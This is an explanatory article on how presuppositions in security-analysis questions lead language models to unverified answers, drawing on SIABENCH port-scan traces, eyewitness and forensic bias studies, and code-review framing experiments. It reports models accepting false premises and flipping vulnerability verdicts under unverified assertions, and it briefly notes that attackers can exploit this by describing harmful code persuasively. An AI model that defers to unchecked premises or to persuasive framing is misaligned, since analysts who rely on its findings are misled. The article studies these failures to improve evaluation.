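# Presupposition in Security Questions: How Assumed Facts Lead Language Models to Unverified Answers

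## What a question takes for granted

In linguistics and the philosophy of language, a presupposition is something that a sentence takes for granted and does not assert or ask about. The question "What is the IP responsible for conducting the port scan activity?" has several. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, quote it from a set of training exercises for security analysts, which they adapted to test language models. Anyone who asks it in earnest assumes that:

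1. a port scan took place;
2. one IP address carried it out;
3. the evidence at hand identifies that address.

A language model that replies with an address has gone along with all of this, whether or not it looked.

### The network terms

An IP address is the number computers on a network use to find one another. Networks carry data in small units called packets, each with a source address and a destination address. A port is a numbered entry point on a machine. Web servers usually listen on port 80 or 443. To open a connection under TCP, the protocol most such services use, one machine sends a SYN packet (short for "synchronise") to a port on the other. The second machine acknowledges the packet if a service is listening on that port, and usually sends back a refusal if not.

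In a port scan, someone tries to connect to many ports or machines and learns from the replies which services are reachable. Google Cloud's documentation for its threat detectors distinguishes horizontal scanning, which tries the same port on many addresses, from vertical scanning, which tries many ports on one address. A single SYN packet does not prove that someone is scanning, since every ordinary TCP connection starts with one. Analysts recognise a scan by its pattern, typically one source that tries many ports or machines and exchanges little data with any of them.

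Analysts often look for the pattern in a packet capture, a file that records network traffic packet by packet. Many work in a security operations centre, the team that watches over an organisation's systems, and spend much of their day on alerts, the automatic warnings that detection software raises about suspicious activity. A great many alerts are false positives, as Jajodia and colleagues note. Google Cloud, for example, documents an alert for port scanning by an AI agent. The alert has low severity by default, and its instructions are to check the logs and any related alerts, which may indicate whether the activity was malicious or only poor practice. An analyst who skips those steps and writes "Which agent ran the port scan?" presupposes that an agent ran one, which the alert alone does not establish.

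### How words carry an assumption

Linguists call a word or construction that introduces a presupposition a "presupposition trigger". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) lists verbs such as "know" and "stop", clauses with "before" or "after", and definite descriptions (phrases of the form "the so-and-so"). For instance, someone who says that China has stopped stockpiling metals takes for granted that it used to stockpile them.

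The port scan question contains two definite descriptions, one inside the other. "The port scan activity" presupposes that a port scan took place. "The IP responsible for conducting" it presupposes that there is such an address and, on the standard account of definite descriptions, only one. If forty machines had shared the scanning, the scan would be real, but no single address would be responsible for it.

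The idea goes back to Gottlob Frege, who observed in 1892 that someone who asserts "Kepler died in misery" presupposes that the name "Kepler" designates something, and that "Kepler did not die in misery" has the same presupposition. Sander (2021), in *Understanding Frege's notion of presupposition*, argues that Frege confined the notion to proper names, which for Frege included any expression that purports to refer to an object. One such expression that Sander discusses, "the separation of Schleswig-Holstein from Denmark", refers to an event, much as "the port scan activity" does.

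Philosophers have disagreed about statements in which the description refers to nothing. The stock example is a statement about the king of France when France has no king. According to lecture notes from the University of Washington, Bertrand Russell held that such a statement is false, while P. F. Strawson held that it is neither true nor false. Abrusán and Szendrői recall that Strawson felt "squeamish" about calling such sentences false. His view leads to a definition still in use, on which one sentence presupposes another if and only if the second is true whenever the first is true or false. Suppose that nobody scanned the network, but a model reports that address A is the IP responsible for the port scan activity. Russell would call the report false, and Strawson would say that it has no truth value. Neither would call it true, so an investigator doesn't need to settle their disagreement.

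Robert Stalnaker attributed presuppositions to speakers rather than sentences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he defined a presupposition as a condition that a speaker would normally expect to belong to the common ground, meaning what the parties to a conversation jointly treat as settled. This definition covers the assumption that the evidence identifies the address, which no word in the question triggers. The asker expects the packet capture to provide the answer, just as someone writing in English expects readers to know English. That expectation can be wrong even when the traffic plainly shows a scan, because the sender may have forged the source address or dozens of machines may share one address behind a router.

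### From statements to questions

Strawson's definition has to be adapted for questions, which are neither true nor false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* gives Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel's 1976 version, in which a question presupposes a statement if and only if the statement must be true for the question to have a true answer. "Who was the President of the USA in 1978?" presupposes that the country had exactly one President that year. Eastern Illinois University's *Presuppositions of Questions and Commands* offers a rule that is easier to apply: a question presupposes whatever all its direct answers presuppose. Direct answers to "Why did Rex start the fire?" take the form "Rex started the fire because...", which presupposes that Rex started the fire, so the question presupposes it too.

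Both rules give the same result for the port scan. A direct answer has the form "The IP responsible is such-and-such", and no answer of that form is true unless a scan took place. Theorists call "There was no port scan" a corrective answer, and most, following Belnap and Steel, do not count it as a direct answer. Duží and Číhalová (2015), in *Questions, Answers, and Presuppositions*, likewise hold that a question with an untrue presupposition has no unambiguous direct answer. A respondent who considers only direct answers can therefore choose only among IP addresses.

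Scholars disagree about whether the question word adds a presupposition of its own, a dispute reviewed in *Presuppositional and dynamic aspects of questions* (Richard, 2026). Jerrold Katz and Paul Postal, and later Veneeta Dayal, held that "Who went into the cellar yesterday?" presupposes that someone did. Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof, and also Jonathan Ginzburg, saw only a conversational implicature, an inference that a listener draws because the speaker bothered to ask. There is good evidence that the inference is weaker than an ordinary presupposition. One can say "Who cheated? Maybe nobody cheated", but it is odd to ask who cheated at the exam and then add that maybe there was no exam. And if Bill and Mary both think that no one came to a party, we can say that they agree on who came, which suggests that "no one" is a proper answer to "who came?".

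Richard proposes that "who" and "what" are ambiguous. In one story, John finds a sock on the cellar floor and asks his family who went into the cellar yesterday. He has a particular person in mind, whoever left the sock, and if they reply "nobody" he will think they are hiding something. In the other, John smells what might be a gas leak and wants to know when it began. He asks his family the same question, but now "nobody" is a useful reply, because he learns that he has to look elsewhere.

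As with the exam question, it would be odd to ask for the IP responsible for the port scan activity and add that maybe there was no port scan. The phrase "the port scan activity" presupposes that a scan happened, whichever side is right about "what". The dispute matters more for a shorter wording such as "Who scanned the network?". The asker may have seen a scan or may only be checking whether one happened, and a model that receives only the sentence has little evidence of which. "Which address scanned the network?" is clearer, since linguists agree that "which" with a singular noun presupposes an answer.

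### The negation test

The usual way to detect a presupposition is to negate the sentence and see which implications remain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses the example "It's the knave that stole the tarts", which implies both that somebody stole the tarts and that the knave did something illegal. The negated sentence, "It isn't the knave that stole the tarts", still implies that somebody stole them, which is therefore a presupposition, but no longer implies that the knave did something illegal, which is an ordinary consequence of the original sentence.

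The test does not work on a question directly, because, as Richard points out, one cannot put a question under "it is false that". One can run it on an answer instead:

- Address A is the IP responsible for conducting the port scan activity.
- Address A is not the IP responsible for conducting the port scan activity.

Someone who says either sentence normally assumes there was a scan. Only the first sentence implies that address A made a series of connection attempts.

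Negation alone can be a misleading test for presupposition. "The pie is tasty" and "The pie isn't tasty" both suggest that the speaker has tried the pie, but "If the pie is tasty, it will go quickly" does not, so the encyclopedia recommends trying several constructions. The assumption that a port scan took place remains in "Perhaps address A is the IP responsible for the port scan activity" and in an instruction to block address A if it is the IP responsible. A speaker can cancel this presupposition in the negated sentence about address A by adding "because there was no port scan", but adding the same words to the positive sentence produces a contradiction.

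The test also shows that a neutral question, which first asks whether the event happened and only then asks for details, does not presuppose the event. Jajodia and colleagues' version begins "Is there any evidence of port scanning in the network traffic?" and continues, "If so, what is the IP address responsible for the scanning activity?" Someone who answers the first part with "There is no evidence of port scanning" has not taken a scan for granted. The second part still contains a definite description of the scanning, but the "if" keeps it from presupposing that a scan happened, just as "If there is a knave, then the knave stole the tarts" does not presuppose a knave. Even the neutral question, though, presupposes that if there was scanning, a single address was responsible for it.

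Answering the first part means doing an existence check, which is finding out whether the assumed event happened before answering questions about it. For a port scan, this might involve counting the different ports and machines each source address tried to reach, and how many of its SYN packets were refused or got no reply.

### Loaded questions, leading questions and stated premises

A presupposing question has a direct answer only if some unstated fact is true. Most such questions are harmless. For example, "Where is the packet capture?" presupposes that a capture exists. One usually does, and listeners accept the assumption without questioning it, which linguists call accommodation.

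A loaded question presupposes something that is disputed or that nobody has established. The same question can be loaded or not, depending on what the investigation has found so far. On Monday morning, when an analyst has only an alert to go on, the port scan question is loaded. By the afternoon, a colleague has found the scan in the traffic, and the question is no longer loaded.

A leading question suggests its own answer, which is different from presupposing a fact. "There was a port scan, wasn't there?" is leading, but it leaves the scan open, since "no" answers it directly. The earlier port scan question presupposes a scan but gives no hint about which address to name. Jajodia and colleagues found training questions that do both. "What are the attacker's two IP addresses?" presupposes an attacker and reveals the number of addresses. Another question asked for the URL of "the PHP file"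 that the attacker visited, which revealed the type of file to look for.

An asker can also state the assumption as a premise: "A port scan took place last night. Which address ran it?" This gives the same information, but in a separate sentence that a listener can dispute or ask the source of. Richard uses a similar rewording to tell his two readings apart. If John had found the sock, he could just as well have said that someone went into the cellar and that he would like to know who it was. He could not have said this if he had smelled gas, because he would not know that anyone had gone in. An analyst who tries the same rewording will quickly notice whether they are prepared to assert that there was a scan. Stating the premise does not verify it, however, and a listener may accept a false premise as readily as a false presupposition.

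### True, false and unverified presuppositions

A presupposition can be true but unverified, meaning that it matches what happened on the network but nobody in the exchange has checked it. This is the case in the benchmark, where Jajodia and colleagues used only real attack scenarios for the investigative questions. The scan did happen, but a model that has just opened the file has not yet established that.

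If someone has already confirmed the presupposition, a good answer gives the address and cites the traffic that shows the scan. The presupposition doesn't need to be checked again.

If the assumption is false, a good answer corrects it by reporting that the capture shows no port scan and, where possible, explaining what the asker may have mistaken for one, such as a backup job that opened hundreds of connections to the same server. The answer should also keep to what the file covers, because a capture of one hour's traffic on one part of the network cannot rule out a scan at another time or somewhere else.

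If the presupposition is unverified, the right answer depends on what evidence the respondent has. A respondent with the packet capture should check whether a scan occurred and answer according to the result. If the capture confirms the scan but leaves its source unclear, the respondent should report the scan and decline to name an address. A respondent with no evidence, as when a user types the question into a chat window and attaches nothing, should explain that the scan is unconfirmed and specify which records would settle the question. The respondent can still help conditionally, for example by describing the pattern of SYN packets that would identify the source. But it should not name an address, even one that turns out to be correct, because the asker could not tell a finding from a lucky guess.

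## The port-scanning example, step by step

The port scan question comes from SIABENCH, a benchmark Jajodia and colleagues built to measure how well language models analyse security incidents. It contains 25 scenarios with 229 questions, taken from three training platforms for security analysts: Blue Team Labs Online, CyberDefenders and TryHackMe. Eight scenarios are about network traffic, seven about the contents of a computer's memory, six about malicious software, and four about phishing and server logs. A separate set of 135 alerts tests whether models can distinguish attacks from false alarms.

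The model being tested acts as an agent, running commands on a Linux machine and using the results to decide what to do next. For each question, it receives a description of the incident, the evidence file and instructions for some suitable tools. It repeatedly writes down a thought, runs a command and gets back a summary of the output, written by the same model in a separate step, until it answers, gives up or runs out of turns. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then compares the answer with the correct one, so an agent that names the right address for a bad reason still gets the point.

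The agent answers a scenario's questions one at a time, and later questions often build on earlier ones. For example, after the port scan question, the original exercise asks for the range of ports scanned by "the suspicious host". A model that has picked the wrong host will study the wrong machine. Jajodia and colleagues call this question dependency and list it first among the reasons why GPT-4o-mini, the model in their port scan example, fails.

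### Rewriting the questions

Training platforms write questions for learners, and those questions often contain hints. Jajodia and colleagues wanted questions closer to those in a real investigation, so they rewrote the ones they considered biased, choosing a technique to suit each fault.

When a question assumed an event, as the port scan question does, the team rewrote it as a neutral question, a technique they call open-ended reformulation. Other questions gave away a detail that narrows the search. The question about the PHP file did this, so the rewritten version mentions only "a file". The team also tried to reduce redundancy, and they criticise an earlier benchmark, IRCopilot, for treating the attacker's two addresses as separate tasks.

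Fourteen volunteers with security experience each reviewed nine of the rewritten questions. For each question, they saw the original, the biases the team had found in it, the new version and the technique used to rewrite it. They then rated whether the approach was closer to real investigations, on a scale from 1 to 4 where 2.5 would be neutral. The mean rating was 3.35 among participants with less than a year in a security operations centre and 3.22 among those with a year or more.

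The reviewers clearly liked the rewriting, but before rating it they had read the team's objections to each original question, and nobody had argued for keeping the originals. They also judged only how realistic the approach was, so their ratings don't measure whether models answer the new questions more accurately. Even the rewritten questions give the solver more help than a real incident would. "Is there any evidence of port scanning in the network traffic?" names the kind of attack to look for, which an analyst opening an unfamiliar capture wouldn't know. Jajodia and colleagues accept that some bias remains because their questions guide the solver through the incident.

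### What the capture contains

The question and IP addresses in the port-scanning example match a public exercise on Blue Team Labs Online, for which several people have published solutions. The exercise begins with an alert for "Local to Local Port Scanning", in which one machine on an internal network started scanning another. The solver has to work out from a packet capture whether the activity was malicious.

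The machine at 10.251.96.4 scanned the machine at 10.251.96.5 by sending SYN packets to about a thousand of its ports. One solution, pyr0sec's *Network Analysis*, gives the range as ports 1 to 1024, while another with the same title, z3f1r0's *Network Analysis*, has it start at port 81. The attacker then ran two more tools against the web server on port 80 of 10.251.96.5: gobuster, which guesses the names of hidden pages and directories, and sqlmap, which looks for ways to slip commands into a website's database. Finally, the attacker uploaded a web shell, a small program that runs commands sent to it through the website, and used it to make the server open a connection back to 10.251.96.4.

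So 10.251.96.4 is the right answer and 10.251.96.5 is the victim. Most of the traffic in the file passed between these two machines, and much of it had nothing to do with the scan. A port scan needs only a packet or two for each port, while gobuster and sqlmap send thousands of web requests, so the amount of traffic is a poor guide to which machine did the scanning.

### The answer to the presupposing question

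Jajodia and colleagues gave both versions of the question to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and published extracts from its output. In its first thought on the original version, the model planned to identify the source of "potential port scanning activity" by extracting source addresses and other information from the capture. It did not describe what a scan looks like or how it would recognise one.

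It then ran tshark, Wireshark's command-line program for reading packet captures, with an option that produces a table of conversations. According to Wireshark's manual, each line gives the number of packets and bytes sent in each direction between two parties, the totals, the start time and the duration. The lines are sorted by total packets, with the most first.

The user can choose what counts as a party. If the parties are IP addresses, all traffic between 10.251.96.4 and 10.251.96.5 goes into a single line. The reader can't distinguish the scan from the web traffic, because the table doesn't break the packets down by port. If the parties are combinations of an address and a TCP port, the scan appears as about a thousand short conversations, each involving a different port on the victim. But tshark lists them below the busier web connections, so someone who reads only the top of the table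 will miss them.

According to the summary of the output, the "primary source IP" was 10.251.96.5 and most of the traffic was going to 10.251.96.4. GPT-4o-mini gave 10.251.96.5 as its final answer, but that was the victim's address. Jajodia and colleagues attribute the error to traffic volume, which fits the behavior of a web server, since it often sends more than it receives.

An analyst who acted on this answer might disconnect the web server. That would cut off the web shell but leave the machine that had attacked the server on the network.

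The table was a reasonable place to start. pyr0sec opened the equivalent table in Wireshark's graphical version, with the conversations listed by TCP port, and saw the scan in it. z3f1r0 began by noting which two machines had exchanged the most data, but then filtered for those two and looked at the packets between them. Both were answering the original question, which presupposes a scan. Their solutions show that a solver can take the scan for granted and still look for its pattern. They cannot show how often human solvers make the model's mistake, because people who publish solutions have usually got the answer right.

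### The answer to the neutral question

The rewritten version put the request for evidence of a scan before the request for an address. This time, GPT-4o-mini's first thought described a scan as many connection attempts from a single IP address to various ports. The model planned to look for patterns of SYN packets.

In the command it ran, tshark prints the source address, destination address and destination port of every packet. The rest of the command, `sort | uniq -c | sort -nr`, groups identical lines, counts them and puts the largest count first. A scan shows up in the output as a long run of lines with the same source, the same destination and a different port each time. This is much better evidence than a table of conversations between IP addresses. GPT-4o-mini correctly named 10.251.96.4.

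The model's reasons are less convincing than its answer. The summary of the output put 10.251.96.4 first because it had made the most "connections" to the other machine, 6,365, "primarily on port 80". But the command counted packets, and a single connection uses many packets. The model had also planned to look for SYN packets but did not filter for them, so the count includes all the ordinary web traffic. The 6,365 packets make up more than a third of the 17,508 in the capture. Most of the 6,365 were probably requests from gobuster and sqlmap, since a scan of a thousand ports would not send that many packets to one port.

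10.251.96.4 would probably have come first in this list even if it had never scanned anything. A client's requests to a web server all go to the same port, so the command counts them on one line. The server's replies go to the port the client opened for each connection, normally a new one each time, so the command spreads them over many lines. The top line therefore tends to belong to the busiest client, which in this capture was also the scanner.

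The summary does mention better evidence, a "variety of connection counts for different ports", but it then treats the highest counts as the sign of a scan, when the lines that show the scan have the lowest counts. GPT-4o-mini had chosen a command that could reveal the scan, but it relied mostly on the high-count lines, which could not show one.

### A constructed example

An example with invented numbers helps show why only some measurements can identify a scanner. Machine A sends 1,000 SYN packets from a single port to 1,000 different ports on machine B, and B returns 1,000 replies. Meanwhile, machine C has one open connection to a web server on port 80 of B. C sends 1,000 packets over that connection and receives 4,000.

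| Source | Packets sent | Distinct destination ports |
|---|---|---|
| A (scanner) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| B (victim) | 5,000 | 2 |
| C (web client) | 1,000 | 1 |

An investigator who looks for the address that sent the most packets will name B, the victim, which sent 1,000 replies to A and 4,000 to C. One who looks for the address that contacted the most distinct destination ports will name A.

Without A's traffic, there is no scan. B has still sent 4,000 packets and C 1,000, so the first investigator still names B. Because the method names B whether or not there was a scan, its answer is not evidence that a scan happened. An investigator told to find the scanner would not notice anything wrong.

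The second investigator now finds that B and C have each contacted one port. This strongly suggests that there was no scan, but the investigator will notice only by looking at the counts as well as the ranking. Some address will always have the highest count, or share it, so a program that reports whichever address comes first will name a "scanner" in any capture. To do an existence check, the investigator has to ask whether the highest count is large enough to need explaining. A thousand ports on one machine would be, unlike the single port here, but some cases in between are hard to judge, such as a scanner that tries a few ports a day.

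Counting distinct destination ports can also make a normal web server look like a scanner. If C had made 200 short connections to the web server, B, each from a new port, B's replies would have gone to 200 different ports on C. Without A's traffic, B would then have the highest count. Counting only the packets that open a connection, which have the SYN flag set and the ACK flag unset, avoids this error. B's count would be zero and C's would be one, because all 200 of C's connections went to port 80.

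### A true assumption and a wrong answer

The capture did contain a scan, and GPT-4o-mini's first thought called the scanning "potential", but the model skipped the diagnostic step of checking for the pattern that distinguishes a scan from other traffic. Without that pattern, it had no good way to tell which of the two machines was responsible.

A presupposition can do harm even when it is true. In a port scan, largely the same evidence, SYN packets from one source to many ports, shows both that the scan happened and who did it. An investigator who checks whether the scan happened will therefore usually learn who was responsible. Someone who assumes it happened may skip that check and then have to identify the scanner some other way. This isn't true of every event. If a file has vanished from a server, an analyst can confirm in a second that it is gone and still have no idea who deleted it.

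Jajodia and colleagues conclude that the presupposition biased the model towards picking an address without fully verifying what was happening on the network. The traces are consistent with that, but the rewritten question both removes the assumption and adds a request for evidence of scanning. Either change could have led the model to think about what a scan looks like.

Rewriting the question also probably didn't remove the assumed scan from the model's input. The exercise's introduction states that one internal machine began scanning another. Jajodia and colleagues paraphrased their scenario descriptions, but with an instruction to keep every key idea, and the agent receives the description along with each question. If it did so here, GPT-4o-mini had already been given an account of a scan before it received either version of the question. The added request for evidence is therefore a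 more likely cause of the improvement than the removal of the assumption from the question.

A question can presuppose a scan and still help the solver find it. In one CyberDefenders exercise, the solver is told that an outside address started trying many different ports, which is consistent with a port scan, and has to identify the address. The question therefore includes the description that GPT-4o-mini failed to supply for itself. The platform's suggested solution is to sort the conversations by port and look for a single source that appears next to many different ones. Giving a model this question alongside the other two would help separate the effect of the assumption from the effect of the missing description.

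The pair of traces is weak evidence about models in general. There is one trace for each version, and Jajodia and colleagues chose them as illustrations. Most of the traffic passed between two machines, so a model that guessed between them would get the first version wrong and the second right one time in four. Running the model again might also have given a different result. When the team ran two larger models three times on each task, with settings meant to make the output repeatable, the scores still varied somewhat, and the models did not always use the same commands for similar questions.

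Memorisation can be set aside as an explanation. Published solutions repeat the original question word for word, and some include the correct address underneath. If GPT-4o-mini had memorised one of them in training, it should have done better on the original version, but it did worse.

The benchmark results also suggest that rewording is not enough for a weak model. SIABENCH consists of rewritten questions, and GPT-4o-mini answered on average only about a third of them correctly in each scenario. In their analysis of the wrong answers, Jajodia and colleagues mention that weaker models pick the address with the most packets, while stronger ones analyse the pattern of the scan. GPT-4o-mini made the same mistake on the presupposing question, and weaker models still made it on the revised questions. The team does not report how scores on the original and rewritten versions of the whole set compare,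 which would show how much the wording matters on average.

### When the rewritten question did worse

Jajodia and colleagues also give an example in which rewriting a question made it harder. The evidence was a memory dump, which is a copy of everything in a computer's working memory at one moment. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had deprecated by October 2025.

The answer to the original question was the full URL of the PHP file that the attacker had visited. PHP is a programming language for websites, and addresses of pages written in it often end in ".php". Claude 3.5 Sonnet extracted the readable text from the memory dump and kept only the lines containing ".php", which included several web addresses. The model picked one as notable, a page called index.php on a server at 77.91.124.20, and this was the correct answer.

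The rewritten question was whether there was "any evidence that the attacker visited a URL pointing to a file" and, if so, what the full address was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated this as a question about downloads and searched for lines that contained both "http://" and one of six file extensions typical of programs and archives, such as ".exe" and ".zip". The correct address begins with "http://" but ends in ".php", which was not among the six, so the search missed it. The model tried a few other methods, including a search for files held in memory, then reported that it had found no conclusive evidence and gave up.

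This existence check missed something that existed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet at least described the result accurately. It reported a lack of conclusive evidence and did not claim that the visit had never happened. An analyst who read only "no evidence found" could easily miss the difference, and would need to see the list of six extensions to know how little the search had covered.

The rewriting had again changed two things. It removed the assumption that the attacker had visited a file, and it removed the word "PHP", which had supplied the search term. Losing that word explains the failure almost by itself. The question could have dropped the assumption and kept the word: "Is there any evidence that the attacker visited a PHP file? If so, what is its full URL?" A model given this version would still have to check, and would have the search term it needed. So the example gives little reason to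 think that neutral questions are harder in themselves, but it does show that rewriting a question to remove an assumption can easily remove useful information too.

The word "PHP" was helpful but not essential. In *RedLine Cyberdefenders Lab Writeup*, 0xSky (2026) describes solving this CyberDefenders exercise another way. Searching for "php" produced too much output to be useful, so 0xSky searched for the attacker's IP address, already known from an earlier question, and found the full URL. That search would have worked just as well for the rewritten question.

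0xSky's route also links the web address to the attacker, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet's successful attempt does not. A web address can end up in a computer's memory without anyone having visited it, for example as part of an email or a security program's list of dangerous sites. In the extract that Jajodia and colleagues print, the model finds several PHP addresses, calls one notable and gives it as the answer, with no sign that it looked for evidence of a visit. It may have recognised the address from a published solution, since the exercise had been public for some time, or it may have noticed that the server was the attacker's. Either way, the model accepted the assumption in the question and got the answer right, while on the neutral version it tried to check and found nothing.

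## The view that questions should be reworded

People can respond to mistakes like GPT-4o-mini's by rewording the question, making the model check what the question assumes, or accepting some errors because most assumptions are true. Those who favor rewording argue that a question's wording affects what the answerer looks for, so the asker should remove any assumption that nobody has tested.

The asker is often in the best position to reword the question. An analyst who has seen only an alert knows that nobody has confirmed a scan, but nothing in "What is the IP responsible for conducting the port scan activity?" shows a model whether the analyst has confirmed the scan or is guessing. Rewording takes a few seconds and works with any model. It also makes "There is no evidence of a scan" a direct answer, which it was not under the original wording.

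### Witnesses and forensic examiners

Elizabeth Loftus and Guido Zanni tested whether changing "a" to "the" in a question affects eyewitnesses' answers. Loftus (1975) reports that 100 students watched a short film of a multiple-car accident and immediately filled out a 22-item questionnaire. Six of the items tested the wording. Three of these asked about things that had appeared in the film, and three about things that had not. For half the students, the six questions began "Did you see a...", as in "Did you see a broken headlight?" For the other half, they began "Did you see the...", as in "Did you see the broken headlight?", which presupposes that there was one.

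When students were asked about something that was not in the film, they answered "yes" 15% of the time if the question used "the" and 7% if it used "a". They also said "I don't know" less often when the question used "the".

The port scan question contains the same trigger, so the headlight study is a close human parallel. It may understate the problem, because a student who had seen no broken headlight could answer "no" to either version. "Which car had the broken headlight?" would have made denial harder, as the port scan question does. However, the students had to rely on memory, while a model with a packet capture can check it again.

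Nina Sunde and Itiel Dror (2021) gave 53 digital forensics examiners, who recover and interpret evidence from computers, the same scenario about a leak of confidential information and the same evidence file, which they could recheck. The file was 3GB, and the examiners had four to five hours to analyse it and write a report, according to The Justice Gap. A control group received no other information. The other examiners also read that the suspect had confessed, that she had sided with the workers in a wage conflict (a weak hint of guilt), or, according to Scottish Legal News' *Study reveals worrying biases of forensics experts*, that the police thought she was the victim of a set-up.

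Sunde and Dror then counted how many of 11 traces in the file each examiner had reported. None of the traces was complex, but nobody found all 11, and about two-thirds of the examiners found between five and eight. Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias* reports that examiners who had read that the suspect might be innocent found the fewest traces, those with the weak hint of guilt found the most, and those who had read about a confession found about as many as the control group.

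The confession result doesn't fit well with a simple version of the view. A confession is about as firm an assumption of guilt as an examiner can receive, yet it made little difference to what people found. Perhaps examiners who read about a leak will look for one with or without a confession, so a suggestion of innocence could change their search more.

The examiners also disagreed with others who had received the same information. No group scored above 0.51 on a measure of agreement where anything below 0.667 counts as inadequate. Such large individual differences, with only 53 people in four groups, make the comparison between groups uncertain. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an earlier experiment that avoided this problem by comparing fingerprint examiners with themselves. They changed 17% of their own earlier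 judgements of the same prints after the researchers led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

### Direct and loaded political questions

In *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) asked language models about the same false claims in two ways. They took the claims from the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting advice tool in which parties state whether they agree with policies such as abolishing the euro. In direct questions, they asked whether a party held a position it did not hold. In loaded questions, they asked whether voters had, for instance, "discovered" that the party held it. The verb presupposes the false claim, because people can only discover what is true.

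The team asked 882 loaded questions and 294 direct ones in German, and collected three responses to each from three models. Half of the direct questions were about true claims. Annotators marked each response to a loaded question as rejecting the false claim, accepting it, or leaving the matter unclear. They counted an admission of ignorance as a rejection.

| Model | False claim asked directly: correct | False claim presupposed: rejected | Unclear | Accepted |
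|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.6% | 38.1% | 20.5% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.2% | 20.7% | 48.1% | 31.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.1% | 10.4% | 25.5% | 64.1% |

All three models corrected the false claim more often when the question asked about it directly. This is good evidence for rewording, since a neutral question starts by asking directly whether the claim is true. The advantage looks smaller if we instead count how often the models accepted the claim. GPT-4o answered 36.4% of the direct questions about false claims incorrectly, not much less than the 41.4% of loaded questions in which it accepted the claim. By this measure, Llama 3 did worse on the direct questions than on the loaded ones. The comparison is rough, because only the loaded questions had a category for unclear answers, but it suggests that direct questions mainly replaced vague responses with definite ones.

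Lachenmaier and colleagues also grouped the loaded questions by how many of six direct questions about the same fact a model had answered correctly. Where GPT-4o had answered all six correctly, it rejected the false presupposition on all three attempts for only 53% of the loaded questions. For the rest, it accepted the false claim or gave an unclear answer at least once, although it evidently had the information to correct it. Someone who asked the direct question instead would have got the correct answer.

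The models in this experiment answered from memory, with no file to examine. Lachenmaier and colleagues also collected responses to true presuppositions but did not analyse them, so their results don't show whether rewording does harm when the asker is right.

### Framing in security code review

In a larger experiment, reported in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) asked models whether code files contained a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit. They sampled 250 pairs of files from real projects. Each pair contained a file with a known vulnerability and the same file after developers had patched it. Three of the vulnerable files had no usable content, which left 247.

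Six models examined every file under five framings, with the same task instructions each time. The neutral framing added nothing about whether the code was safe. One framing weakly suggested that the code might be vulnerable, and another asserted that it had a particular type of vulnerability. The remaining two weakly suggested that the code was secure or asserted that it did not have that type.

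Asserting that the code was free of the vulnerability had the largest effect. For five of the models, the share of vulnerable files they flagged fell by 16 to 93.5 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini's share fell from 97.2% to 3.6%. The share for the sixth model, Claude Opus 4.5, fell by 6.9 points, which was not statistically significant. The weaker suggestion that the code was secure sharply lowered detection in GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but lowered it by less than two points in the other four.

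These figures show that a sentence about the code can change a model's verdict while the code stays the same. They do not show that the neutral prompt produced good verdicts. The models flagged most of the patched files too:

| Model | Neutral: vulnerable files flagged | Neutral: patched files flagged | "No vulnerability" asserted: vulnerable files flagged | "No vulnerability" asserted: patched files flagged |
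|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 96.8% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 92.8% | 79.4% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 95.2% | 53.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% | 5.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 95.7% | 75.5% | 54.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.0% | 88.8% | 71.2% |

GPT-4o-mini flagged almost every file under the neutral prompt and almost none after the assertion of safety. In both cases it barely distinguished vulnerable files from patched ones. For all six models, the gap between the flag rates for vulnerable and patched files was wider after the assertion of safety than under the neutral prompt. The framing mostly changed how readily a model reported a vulnerability, and the neutral prompt happened to leave the models very ready to report one.

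Some of the flags on patched files were justified, because the files contained other bugs. Alexopoulos and colleagues examined 240 of these flags by hand and judged 75% to be false alarms. They also read the reasons the models gave for flagging vulnerable files. Under the neutral prompt, 46% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 71% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) of the reasons were incorrect, usually because the model had pointed to something unrelated to the known vulnerability. GPT-4o-mini similarly gave the right address in answer to the neutral port scan question, but most of its reasoning was wrong.

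The models also did not always move in the direction of the hint. The weak suggestion that vulnerabilities might exist lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's detection rate by 25 points. When rewording a standard set of questions, it would help to test the new versions on cases with known answers, including some in which nothing happened.

The team went on to show that attackers can exploit this susceptibility by describing harmful code changes persuasively.

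### Framing statements and presuppositions

The framing statements in the code-review prompts were stated premises, not presuppositions. They left the question open, so a model could contradict them by answering "yes" or "no". In contrast, no direct answer to the port scan question denies that the scan happened.

Researchers sometimes use "presupposition" for both presuppositions and assertions. In *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026), the term includes opinions that a user states outright, such as certainty that the person in a story behaved badly. Linguists would call these assertions.

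In the code-review experiment, unverified words next to the evidence could change the answer. The same can happen with security questions, so an asker has a reason to remove untested claims in either form.

The fall of 93.5 points does not show how much the port scan question would affect a model's answers, because it followed an explicit claim that a flaw was absent, whereas the question presupposes that an attack is present. Explicit claims that a flaw was present made little difference to most of the models, which were already flagging nearly every file. The large falls are more relevant to a question like "Which backup job caused these connections?", which presupposes a harmless explanation and may well lead an analyst to miss an attack.

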